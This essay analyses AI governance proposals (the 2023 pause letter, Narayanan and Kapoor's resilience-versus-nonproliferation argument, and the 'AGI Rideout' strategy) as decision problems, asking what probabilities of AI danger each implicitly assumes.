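In 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause in developing AI beyond GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* describes the purpose as letting the rest of society catch up and giving developers and policymakers time to build systems of governance. This account supplies two options, to continue or to pause, and a bad outcome, in which AI takes societies and governments by surprise. An analyst would have to supply three quantities: the cost *c* of six months' delay, the loss *L* if a dangerous system arrives unexpectedly, and the share *f* of that loss which the extra preparation would prevent. The pause is then worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds

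*c* / (*f* × *L*).

Without these quantities, nobody can calculate the odds the letter's supporters implied. The share *f* may be the hardest to agree on. Two people with the same odds and the same view of the harm could disagree about the pause if only one of them expects governments to use the time well.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essays are the permissive case, because they oppose nonproliferation, their term for limits on who may build or obtain powerful AI. They state more of what an analyst needs. The options are nonproliferation and resilience, and the worst cases include a single point of failure under the first and an uncontrollable superintelligence under the second. They rank the burdens of the two policies but don't measure them. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call resilience "far less burdensome"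 than strict nonproliferation, pointing to the decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military action that nuclear nonproliferation has required.

This ranking settles the choice if nonproliferation also does worse when AI is dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Resilience then does better in both states, and the odds don't matter. But *AI as Normal Technology* also grants that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation seems an appealing approach and "possibly even a necessary one". For a reader who thinks it would work in that case, resilience is the better choice only if the probability of superintelligence is below some threshold. The essays don't give the losses needed to calculate that threshold.

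The later essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify extraordinary regulation, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he leaves the measures vague, and they supply their own examples, such as licences and restrictions on models that anyone can download. An analyst who worked out Thompson's odds from their examples might attribute to him a policy he doesn't support. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access may help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. A menu that treats Restrict and Resilience as alternatives leaves out a brief restriction followed by resilience, and adding that option could change the implied odds again.

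The third proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), advises the United States to ride out the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, rather than race or restrict progress. It recommends making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. The worst outcome its summary describes is a conflict between states that AI has made more likely or more severe. The summary gives no figure for the cost of any of the three options.

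The most important probability for this choice is the chance that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, rather than the chance that AI is dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller say the expectation of such an advantage drives the race. If that expectation is correct, riding out the transition could leave the United States permanently behind a rival, but if it is wrong, racing adds to the risk of war for little gain. A government that follows their advice instead of racing therefore acts as if the chance of such an advantage were below some limit. To calculate that limit, an analyst would need to know how bad it would be to come second, how much racing would improve the chance of coming first, and how much it would add to the risk of war.
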